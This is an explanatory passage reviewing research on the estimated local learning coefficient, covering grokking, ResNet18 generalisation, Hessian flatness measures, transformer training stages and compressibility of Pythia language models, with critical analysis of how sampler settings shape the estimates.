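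Another test in the same study suggests caution about the estimates. A polynomial with freely adjustable coefficients is a regular model, so λ is half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada's estimates were lower than this, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. The sampler's pull is a more likely cause than the one Lakkapragada suggests, which is that a narrow interval makes different polynomials equivalent. Two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, but the difference can be too small for a sampler to detect. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 raises the mean squared error by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so that direction is effectively flat for any practical sampler.

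### Can the coefficient predict the delay?

Lakkapragada also tested whether the free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The hypothesis, based on the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions, is that the delay grows exponentially with the drop in free energy between the memorising and the generalising network. Of 500 networks trained at p = 53, 168 grokked. Among these, larger drops were weakly associated with longer delays.

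A gap in the analogy may explain the weak fit. In the Arrhenius law, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, not on the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating such barriers as future work.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) derives the delay in a simpler model without using the learning coefficient. The task is to tell two classes apart. One input carries the correct label multiplied by a small signal strength ε, and the others are random noise. The model multiplies the useful input by the product of two weights, uv, and each noise input by a single weight.

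Early in training, the noise weights quickly fit chance correlations in the training data, which can give high training accuracy. The useful input's contribution, εuv, starts small and grows along an S-shaped curve over a time proportional to 1/ε. Accuracy on new data becomes high only when this contribution is large compared with the noise weights. This delay occurs even without weight decay, and too much weight decay can prevent the model from ever reaching the target accuracy.

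When there are fewer noise inputs than training examples, this model's training objective has only two minima, which are mirror images and make the same predictions. There is no separate memorising minimum, so the delay cannot come from a choice between solutions with different learning coefficients. One of Gning and Dohmatob's experiments has 360 noise inputs. Without weight decay, the learning coefficient at the correct solution is then 361/2 = 180.5 for every positive ε, but the delay grows roughly tenfold when ε is ten times smaller and εuv starts from the same value.

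## An image classifier: ResNet18 and test accuracy

Lau and colleagues found that training settings that gave the image classifier ResNet18 higher test accuracy also gave lower estimates of the local learning coefficient, even among networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly. This is the best-known evidence that the estimate is related to generalisation in a realistic network. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sampler's settings and the noise in training could produce much of the same pattern.

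### The experiments

ResNet18 is a convolutional network with skip connections and about 11 million parameters. Lau and colleagues trained it with SGD on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They changed one setting at a time and used five random seeds for each value. The settings included momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, and the weight penalty, which adds α times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss.

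| Setting varied | Values | Training steps | Estimates plotted | Test accuracy plotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | 30,000 | 2,000–8,000 | 55–75% |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | 100,000 | 0–8,000 | 55–75% |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | 20,000 | 1,000–7,000 | 65–78% |
| Learning rate, momentum 0.9 | 0.005 to 0.2 | 30,000 | 0–6,000 | 65–75% |
| Batch size, momentum 0.9 | 16 to 1,024 | 100,000 | 0–6,000 | 70–78% |
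| Penalty α, momentum 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 | 15,000 | 0–8,000 | 50–80% |
| Penalty α, no momentum | 0 to 0.1 | 50,000 | 0–8,000 | 40–70% |

The last two columns give the approximate axis ranges in the plots by Lau and colleagues. The curves follow whole training runs, so the ranges do not give final values for particular settings. The accuracies are modest for CIFAR-10, where ResNet18 can exceed 90 per cent with data augmentation, but not unusual for plain training. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports about 78 per cent for another ResNet18.

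Lau and colleagues chose the sampler settings in one calibration run and used the same settings for all networks within each series. The chains had 2,000 to 3,000 steps, with batches of 2,048 images and γ = 1, and they used only the last tenth of each chain. The step size was 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the penalty series.

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum raised test accuracy and lowered the estimated learning coefficient. The training loss fell to about zero in most runs, so it could not be used to distinguish the networks. For the weight penalty, Lau and colleagues conclude only that a stronger penalty goes with a lower estimate. They show 95 per cent confidence intervals but give no correlation coefficient for any series.

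They also manually removed runs with negative estimates or divergent chains, and say these runs were too rare to change the curves. The table's 46 settings, with five seeds each, would make 230 runs, but the paper's account of computing resources lists 208. Some of the difference may come from runs that two series shared.

### How to read the estimates

Nobody knows the true local learning coefficient of a ResNet18, so the estimates can't be calibrated against it. Lau and colleagues therefore compare only networks that differ in a single setting. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) similarly gives some credence to the order of its estimates for transformers but cannot guarantee their values.

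The size of the estimates shows how far the sampler moved from the trained network. With 50,000 images and the usual temperature, nβ is about 4,600, so an estimate of 8,000 means that the sampled networks' average loss was 1.7 higher than the trained network's. Random guessing among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. An estimate of 2,000 still means an excess loss of 0.43, which is large for the purpose of estimating λ.

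The trained networks fit the training images almost perfectly but misclassify a fifth or more of the test images, so they are also not close to a minimum of the population loss and, strictly speaking, have no local learning coefficient.

The λ/n formula also doesn't give realistic errors from these estimates. For λ = 2,000 it gives 0.04, but a network that misclassifies a quarter of the test images has a test loss of at least 0.17, because it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half whenever it is wrong.

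### A common cause

The series for learning rate, batch size and momentum are less independent than they seem. To a first approximation, the noise in SGD grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size and by one minus the momentum. The three series vary this ratio by factors of 40, 64 and 10. If noisier training raises accuracy and lowers the estimated learning coefficient through separate mechanisms, the two will be correlated even though neither affects the other.

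A stricter test would compare networks with identical settings but different seeds. If the estimate tracks generalisation, the networks with lower estimates should be more accurate. Lau and colleagues averaged over their five seeds, and five would be too few for this test anyway.

Another approach is to use an optimiser that acts on the geometry directly. Entropy-SGD seeks parameters with a low local free energy, so it should find minima with low learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues compared it with ordinary SGD on handwritten digits, using a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters and 80 repetitions for each optimiser. The estimated coefficients were all on the order of 1,000 and varied little between seeds. As expected, they were lower for entropy-SGD. Lau and colleagues did not report whether the entropy-SGD networks were also more accurate.

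Scherlis and Belrose instead changed how well a network generalised. They trained a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate "poison" set. The poisoned network still fitted its ordinary training data but generalised worse than an unpoisoned one, and it ended with a smaller volume of similar networks around it. Its volume had been the larger of the two for much of training, but the order reversed after about 30,000 steps, when the two networks' losses on held-out data also diverged. A change in SGD noise is unlikely to explain this. However, the experiment measured a volume at a fixed tolerance, not an exponent, so settling the matter for λ would require a similar test of the estimated coefficient.

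### Parameter count, determinant and trace

The parameter count is 11 million in every run, so it cannot explain any of the differences in accuracy. Measures of flatness, however, can vary between runs. They are based on the old idea that if the loss stays low in a wide region around the trained weights, specifying them takes less precision and the network should generalise better.

One such measure comes from approximating the loss near the minimum by a quadratic bowl. The free energy is then

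F ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + (d/2)·log n + ½·log det H,

up to a bounded term, where det H is the determinant of the Hessian. A single flat direction makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, although the free energy itself stays finite. Lau and colleagues accordingly call this measure ill-defined for neural networks.

The trace of the Hessian avoids this problem. It is closely related to PAC-Bayes flatness, which takes its name from a family of bounds on the error of randomly perturbed predictors. The usual version adds Gaussian noise u to the trained weights, with variance σ² in every coordinate, and measures the average rise in loss. For small noise,

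L(w* + u) − L(w*) ≈ g·u + ½·Σ Hᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ,

where g is the gradient. The first term averages to zero. In the second, the average of uᵢuⱼ is σ² if i = j and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of the Hessian survives, and the average rise is

½·σ²·trace(H).

The estimated learning coefficient is also an average rise in loss, multiplied by nβ, but its perturbed weights are drawn from the localised posterior. This distribution is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones, and it need not be Gaussian. The next table compares the two averages for single directions, with σ = 0.1, a long chain and a large nβ.

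| Loss | Hessian | Rise under Gaussian noise | Rise under the posterior × nβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50u² | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ½u² | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| u⁴ | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.25 |

The steepest directions dominate the trace. Under the posterior, every quadratic direction contributes equally and the quartic direction contributes half as much as each of those, as in λ.

The ResNet18 chains were too short to gain the full benefit of this. A perfect sampler that starts at the minimum contributes

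½·(1 − exp(−ε·nβh·t))

after t steps of size ε in a direction of curvature h, if the pull is negligible. For the learning-rate series, this is 0.46 for h = 1, 0.12 for h = 0.1 and 0.013 for h = 0.01, although each direction adds 0.5 to the true coefficient. In the gentle directions the chain had only spread into a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of about 0.024. There, the estimate is simply PAC-Bayes flatness times nβ. A fall in the estimate could therefore reflect lower curvature in many gentle directions, with no change in λ.

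### Dinh's rescaling argument

Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that flatness cannot explain generalisation by itself, because one can change flatness at will without changing the function the network computes. The simplest case is a single ReLU unit with positive inputs, y = w₂·(w₁x)₊, and a true slope of 1. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is ½·(w₁w₂ − 1)², and the trace of the Hessian at a minimum is w₁² + w₂².

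The trace is 2 at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and 100.01 at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10, and more extreme rescaling can make it arbitrarily large. Rescaling doesn't change the predictions, so the test accuracy stays the same. Any flat minimum of a ReLU network can therefore be rescaled into an arbitrarily sharp one that generalises equally well.

The true coefficient is 1/2 at all these minima. A long chain would return about 0.50 at both of the points above, but a short one may not. If the loss were a hundred times smaller, a chain with the ResNet18 settings would return 0.03 at the first point and 0.46 at the second. Lau and colleagues found stable estimates when they rescaled small ReLU networks, but they used the known rescaling factor to set the sampler's step size in each layer by hand. Nobody knows the corresponding factors for a trained ResNet18, and the ResNet18 experiments used plain SGLD.

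This matters because the standard ResNet18 has a scaling symmetry in almost every layer. It normalises the output of each convolution, so doubling the convolution's weights leaves the function unchanged and divides the curvature in those weights by four. The gradient is perpendicular to these weights, so each SGD step increases their norm, and larger steps increase it more. High learning rates could lower the estimate through this effect alone.

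A weight penalty shrinks the weights, which should raise the curvature and the estimate, but the estimates fell in the penalty series too. That series has a different flaw, which is that training minimised the cross-entropy plus the penalty while the sampler used the cross-entropy alone. At a minimum of the sum, the cross-entropy still has a slope of 2α times the length of the weight vector, so the sampler drifts from its starting point towards lower cross-entropy. With α = 0.1 and a weight vector of length 5, the slope is 1. If the slope stayed constant, a chain with the settings of this series would return an estimate about 1,000 too low.

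### Comparisons with other measures

No independent replication of the ResNet18 experiments appears to exist, and no published ranking of generalisation measures appears to include the estimated local learning coefficient. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), the closest in design, trains ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, optimisers and weight penalties, and compares its own measure with the Hessian trace, PAC-Bayes flatness and several others. Adding the estimate to such a comparison would be straightforward but would take a lot of compute.

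Studies of this kind usually report Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if a measure orders every pair of networks the same way as their generalisation gap (the difference between training and test performance), 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it reverses every pair. A "granulated" version averages over comparisons in which only one training setting changes, as in the series of Lau and colleagues. According to *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), an earlier study of over 10,000 models found granulated scores of 0.360 for a PAC-Bayes measure and 0.398 for a worst-case sharpness measure, both combined with the size of the weights. If there are no ties, a score of 0.4 means that 70 per cent of pairs are in the right order.

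Some measures that use the whole Hessian do much better. *Flatness After All?* (2025) reports a Kendall coefficient of 0.84 for the soft rank of the Fisher information matrix, which counts large eigenvalues in full and small ones in part. The trace and the largest eigenvalue did significantly worse. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also found that a measure based on the full spectrum had the strongest correlation, while the largest eigenvalue had a weak negative correlation.

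The soft rank is encouraging for the estimated coefficient because the two are closely related. Muta and Imaizumi discuss a classical count of this type, MacKay's effective dimension, which is the sum of hᵢ/(hᵢ + a) over the eigenvalues hᵢ of the Hessian, for some constant a. For a quadratic loss and a perfect sampler, the estimated coefficient is exactly half this sum, with a = γ/(nβ). A high correlation for the estimate would therefore not show that singularities matter, since a count of Hessian eigenvalues might correlate just as well.

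Results also depend on which training setting varies. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) tested many generalization measures on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Many of them ranked networks roughly at chance or worse when only the learning rate changed, but were more reliable when only the weight penalty changed. If the same holds for uncorrupted images, the series in which Lau and colleagues varied the learning rate is a harder test than it appears.

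The clearest contrary result concerns flatness rather than λ. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with regularisation generally ended at sharper points than networks trained without it. But among the unregularised networks, a learning rate of 0.01 gave flatter minima and better performance, so a flatness measure might have reproduced the learning-rate series of Lau and colleagues. The penalty series would better distinguish flatness from λ, but only if someone repeats it with a sampler whose loss includes the penalty.

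## Language models: training stages, compression and uncalibrated numbers

In small transformers, the estimated local learning coefficient rises and falls during training, and several of its turning points coincide with changes in what the model can do. In larger language models, checkpoints with higher estimates are harder to compress. But the sampler's settings largely determine the scale of these estimates, so they cannot be read as values of the learning coefficient λ.

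### Stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the learning coefficient throughout the training of two transformers. One is a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the Pile, a large text collection. The other has about 50,000 parameters and learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each input lists pairs (x, y) that follow one hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model predicts the y for the last x.

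They smoothed the curve of estimates and drew a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. Then they looked for changes in the model that they could measure without the sampler. The table shows what they found in the language model.

| Training steps | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | learns which token tends to follow which | predictions come closest to the observed pair frequencies near step 900 |
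| 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three or four tokens | loss on these sequences falls relative to other text, and removing position information begins to hurt |
| 6,500–8,500 | heads in the first layer attend to the previous token | attention on random test sequences |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form in the second layer | attention to earlier copies of the current token, and better predictions late in a text |
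| after 17,000 | none found | – |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. For example, the model splits the name "Dursley" into three tokens, and after this stage it predicts them better if the name has already appeared in the text.

The estimate of λ for the language model fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, although the model was gaining a new ability. The regression model learned within 1,000 steps to predict zero, the best guess without looking at the examples, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. Its estimate also fell, from then until step 320,000, while many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that these shrinking weights explain part of the drop. Weights that are small but not zero would lower the estimate without lowering λ.

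The main stages appeared in all five training runs of each model. The evidence for what the stages mean is less rigorous than it looks, because the researchers searched for changes after they knew where the boundaries were. Where a boundary falls also depends on the smoothing and the spacing of checkpoints. The heads that later work together as an induction mechanism had already begun to connect one stage earlier. Still, the estimate contains information that simpler measures lack. In the regression model, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian missed three of the four boundaries, though nobody tested whether counting the curved directions would have found them.

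### Coefficients for single attention heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* reports separate estimates for the attention heads of the same language model. The sampler varies one head's weights and holds all other weights fixed, so the estimate measures how precisely that head's weights have to be set, given the rest of the network.

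The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. A clustering algorithm given only the curves grouped the heads by function. The researchers had determined these functions from attention patterns and from the damage caused by removing a head. In the second layer, heads with higher final estimates had memorised more token sequences, while heads with lower estimates followed simple rules, such as induction or closing an open bracket.

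The researchers also estimated learning coefficients on computer code, where repeated names and syntax are common. They expected higher estimates for induction heads and lower ones for heads that store phrases from ordinary text, and both predictions were correct. The model's two induction heads had almost identical estimates on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code. Removing that head harmed the model's performance most in passages full of punctuation and special characters.

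The estimates for individual heads do not add up to the coefficient of the whole model. In y = w₁w₂x with a true slope of 1, each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 when the other is fixed, but the two together also have a coefficient of 1/2 rather than 1. The estimates on code have a further weakness because the definition requires the head's weights to be at a minimum of the loss on code, which is unlikely for a model trained on mixed text.

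### A general solution that gives way to a memorised one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the coefficient to explain why some networks learn a general method and then abandon it. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on the regression task, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of M rules. A transformer can solve this task in two ways:

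- Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, works for any rule.
- The memorising solution knows the M rules and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. It has a lower loss on the training distribution but fails on new rules.

The fully trained models memorised the rules when there were up to 128 of them, and used something close to ridge regression when there were 362 or more. With between 16 and 128 rules, the loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression during training and then rose. These models' outputs on ordinary training sequences changed at the same time. When Carroll and colleagues reduced the outputs of all models at all checkpoints to two dimensions, the paths of these models bent towards ridge regression before turning to the memorising solution.

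The explanation is based on the Bayesian free energy, n·L + λ·log n. Suppose that the general solution has λ = 100, and the memorising one has λ = 150 but a loss lower by 0.01. The posterior puts more weight on the general solution until 0.01·n exceeds 50·log n, which happens at about 55,000 observations. If training time plays a role similar to n, a network would reach the general solution first and the memorising one later. With more rules, the memorising solution should have a higher coefficient and a smaller advantage in loss, so the switch should happen later.

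The estimates for the memorising models rose with M and crossed the level for ridge regression at about the number of rules where the detour begins. Above M = 32 they unexpectedly stopped rising, which may mean that the transformers had not fully memorised the rules.

A direct comparison would need both solutions' coefficients for the same number of rules, M. Carroll and colleagues instead estimated the coefficient for ridge regression from a model trained on unlimited rules and used that value for every M, although the coefficient depends on the data distribution. Their account also predicts that ridge regression is always replaced eventually, but with many rules this never happened during training. The trade-off also doesn't explain the falling estimates reported by Hoogland and colleagues, because it describes a move from simple to complex solutions.

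### The coding argument

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives a connection between learning coefficients and compression from the minimum description length principle, which judges a model by how briefly it can encode the data. Such a connection would give estimates of the coefficient a meaning outside Bayesian statistics.

Their argument uses a two-part code. The sender first describes a probability distribution from a model that the receiver also knows, and then sends the data in a code built for that distribution. The redundancy is the extra length compared with a code built for the true distribution. They prove that some two-part code has a redundancy of

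λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded random term,

as follows:

1. Choose a finite grid of distributions so that every distribution in the model is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from a grid point.
2. Give each grid point a codeword of length −log f, where f is the share of parameter space that comes within ε of it. Distributions that many parameters produce get short codewords.
3. By the volume law, the codeword for a grid point close to the truth has a length of about λ·log(1/ε) − (m − 1)·log log(1/ε).
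4. Using a grid point instead of the true distribution lengthens the encoded data by about n·ε. Setting ε to a constant divided by n keeps this cost bounded. A finer grid would lengthen the codeword without a comparable saving, because n observations cannot locate the truth more precisely.

The theorem requires a true distribution that the model can represent exactly, independent data, finitely many outcomes, and probabilities that never fall below some positive value. For text, Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one data point.

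The step from this code to practical compression is informal. Rounding every weight to a grid of spacing h replaces a point by a cell of volume proportional to h^d. If the cell may not be larger than the near-optimal region V(ε), the number of bits needed per weight is about

(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε),

where ε is now the tolerated rise in loss. But a cell can have a smaller volume than the region and still stick out of it. For the two-parameter loss w₁², the formula gives ¼·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. Rounding w₁ accurately enough takes ½·log₂(1/ε) bits, and a uniform grid spends the same number on w₂, which does not matter at all. The formula describes what an ideal scheme could save, and uniform rounding cannot exploit every flat direction.

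### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on nine Pythia language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They compressed the models mainly by quantisation, clipping very large weights and rounding the rest to evenly spaced levels. They chose the clipping point that gave the lowest loss, then found the smallest number of levels at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. A model that needs more levels is less compressible.

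| Compression method | Relation to the estimate | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, tuned clipping | more levels needed as the estimate rises, R² of 0.98 or more | linear only over selected checkpoints |
| Quantisation, no clipping | same direction | poorer linear fits |
| Replacing weight matrices by products of smaller ones | less compression tolerated as the estimate rises | flat late in training at 6.9 billion parameters |
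| Noise proportional to each weight | less noise tolerated, for the most part | – |
| Equal noise on all weights | no simple relation | the size of the weights also changes during training |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | not compared | loss curves too ragged |

Changing the tolerated rise in loss had little effect on the results. The linear fits are weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 suggests, because they compare checkpoints from a single training run. The estimate rises smoothly during training in all but the smallest models, and plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves. Two quantities that rise steadily will usually fit a line well over a limited range. For example, a linear fit between the logarithm and the square root of the training step, taken at 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 steps, has an R² of 0.98. A stricter test would compare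 models that have trained for the same number of steps but have different estimates.

The fits also do not test the formula itself. It predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, rises linearly with the coefficient, whereas Urdshals and colleagues describe their fits in terms of the number of levels. The slope is also far from the predicted one. With a tolerance of 0.5, if the largest model's coefficient rises by 300, the required precision should rise by 300 divided by 6.9 billion, or 0.00000004 bits per weight. Even going from 100 levels to 102 adds 0.03 bits per weight. The formula could only account for such a change if the true coefficient rose several hundred thousand times as much as the estimate.

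### Why the estimates are in the hundreds

Urdshals and colleagues list the size of the estimates as an unsolved problem. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. For a regular model with 6.9 billion parameters, λ would be 3.45 billion.

The sampler's settings alone would produce estimates of this size. The sampler ran at nβ = 30, so an estimate of 300 means the sampled networks had an average loss 10 higher than the trained one. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly gives a loss of only 10.8. An estimate of a million would require the loss to rise by more than 33,000. The estimate therefore stays in the hundreds even if the true coefficient is ten thousand or a billion.

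The pull towards the trained weights was also strong, with γ = 300. At these settings, even a perfect sampler counts only half the true contribution of a direction with curvature 10, and less for flatter directions. If all curvatures are far below 10, the estimate is approximately the trace of the Hessian divided by 20, which is a measure of flatness. The agreement with quantisation is therefore weaker evidence about λ. Rounding the weights and sampling near them both measure how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, so the two could agree even if neither depended on the exponent of the volume law.

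The usual β = 1/log n would give nβ ≈ 72,000 for a million data points. Hoogland and colleagues found such values impractical. As nβ grows, the gradient begins to overwhelm the random noise, and the sampler needs smaller steps, larger batches and longer chains. They replaced n with the batch size, which gave nβ ≈ 22 for their language model. Urdshals and colleagues, by contrast, say that 1/log n is too small for stable estimation. Their settings are consistent with this only if n is their batch size of 32, which makes n/log n about 9. If n is instead the size of a million-example data set, their β is about 2,400 times smaller than 1/log n.

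Because the estimates change with β in practice, Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model at fixed settings, and assume that β does not distort the comparison. Comparisons between model sizes are less reliable, because the step size fell from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest.

The computing time required makes it hard to improve these estimates. Following the 3-million-parameter model through training took about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor, though later runs with fewer chains took much less computation. A single estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200. Raising nβ from 30 to 72,000 would require steps about 2,400 times smaller. If the chain still had to travel as far, one estimate would take almost a year on the H200.

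### Patterns that the sampler misses

Chen and Murfet (2025) propose in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that such estimates describe a simplified version of the data. They start from a table of the probabilities q(y|x) that a token sequence y follows a context x. Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of patterns called modes, each with a singular value that measures its size. In the Pile, for example, one mode links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the token "to". If x is always followed by y, and y never follows anything else, the pair forms its own mode. The singular value of this mode is the square root of the probability of x, so rare pairs give small modes.

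Dropping the small modes and taking the closest probability distribution gives what they call the effective distribution. Their theorem compares two samplers that start at the same weights and receive the same random noise, one using the real data and the other the effective distribution. Suppose that, throughout the region they explore, the dropped modes change the gradient by less than A and the loss by less than B. The argument is as follows:

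1. At each step, the missing modes push the two samplers apart by an amount proportional to A. Curvature can widen the gap further, at a rate that depends on M, the largest curvature in the region.
2. The pull towards the trained weights draws them together again. If γ is greater than nβM, it wins, and the distance between them stays below A/(γ/(nβ) − M).
3. The loss changes by at most Q per unit of distance, where Q is the largest gradient. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates therefore differ, with high probability, by little more than

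nβ · [ Q·A/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2B ].

With nβ = 10, γ = 300, Q = 10, M = 20, and A and B both equal to 0.001, this is 0.03, too small for any practical sampler to detect. The theorem does not show that A and B are small for a real transformer. Chen and Murfet argue that they plausibly are, because a model that has not yet learned coarse distinctions, or lacks the capacity for fine ones, has little gradient towards the small modes.

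The bound grows with nβ, so Chen and Murfet compare the inverse temperature to a dial that sets the resolution. Suppose a pattern occurs in one context in 10,000 and the weight encoding it has a curvature of 0.0001. That weight adds 1/2 to the true coefficient. With γ = 300, nβ would have to reach 3 million before even a perfect sampler measured half of that contribution.

The account may also explain why the estimator gives stable results for networks still in training, which are not at a minimum of the loss. Such a network could be close to a minimum for the modes it has already learned. Chen and Murfet do not claim to have settled this. The strong pull offers a simpler explanation, because in a direction without curvature, a slope of 1 lowers the estimate by (nβ)²/γ, which is only 3 at the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used.

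For the largest Pythia model, Chen and Murfet give nβ = 10 and γ = 300 as typical settings, so the theorem applies only if no curvature exceeds 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but cite a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 150 for a small image classifier. Meeting the condition also lowers the estimate. If the pull γ exceeds nβ times the curvature in every direction, even a perfect sampler counts every quadratic direction at less than half its true contribution. So if a model's loss is quadratic near the minimum, the theorem guarantees insensitivity to small modes only at settings where the estimate is far below λ.
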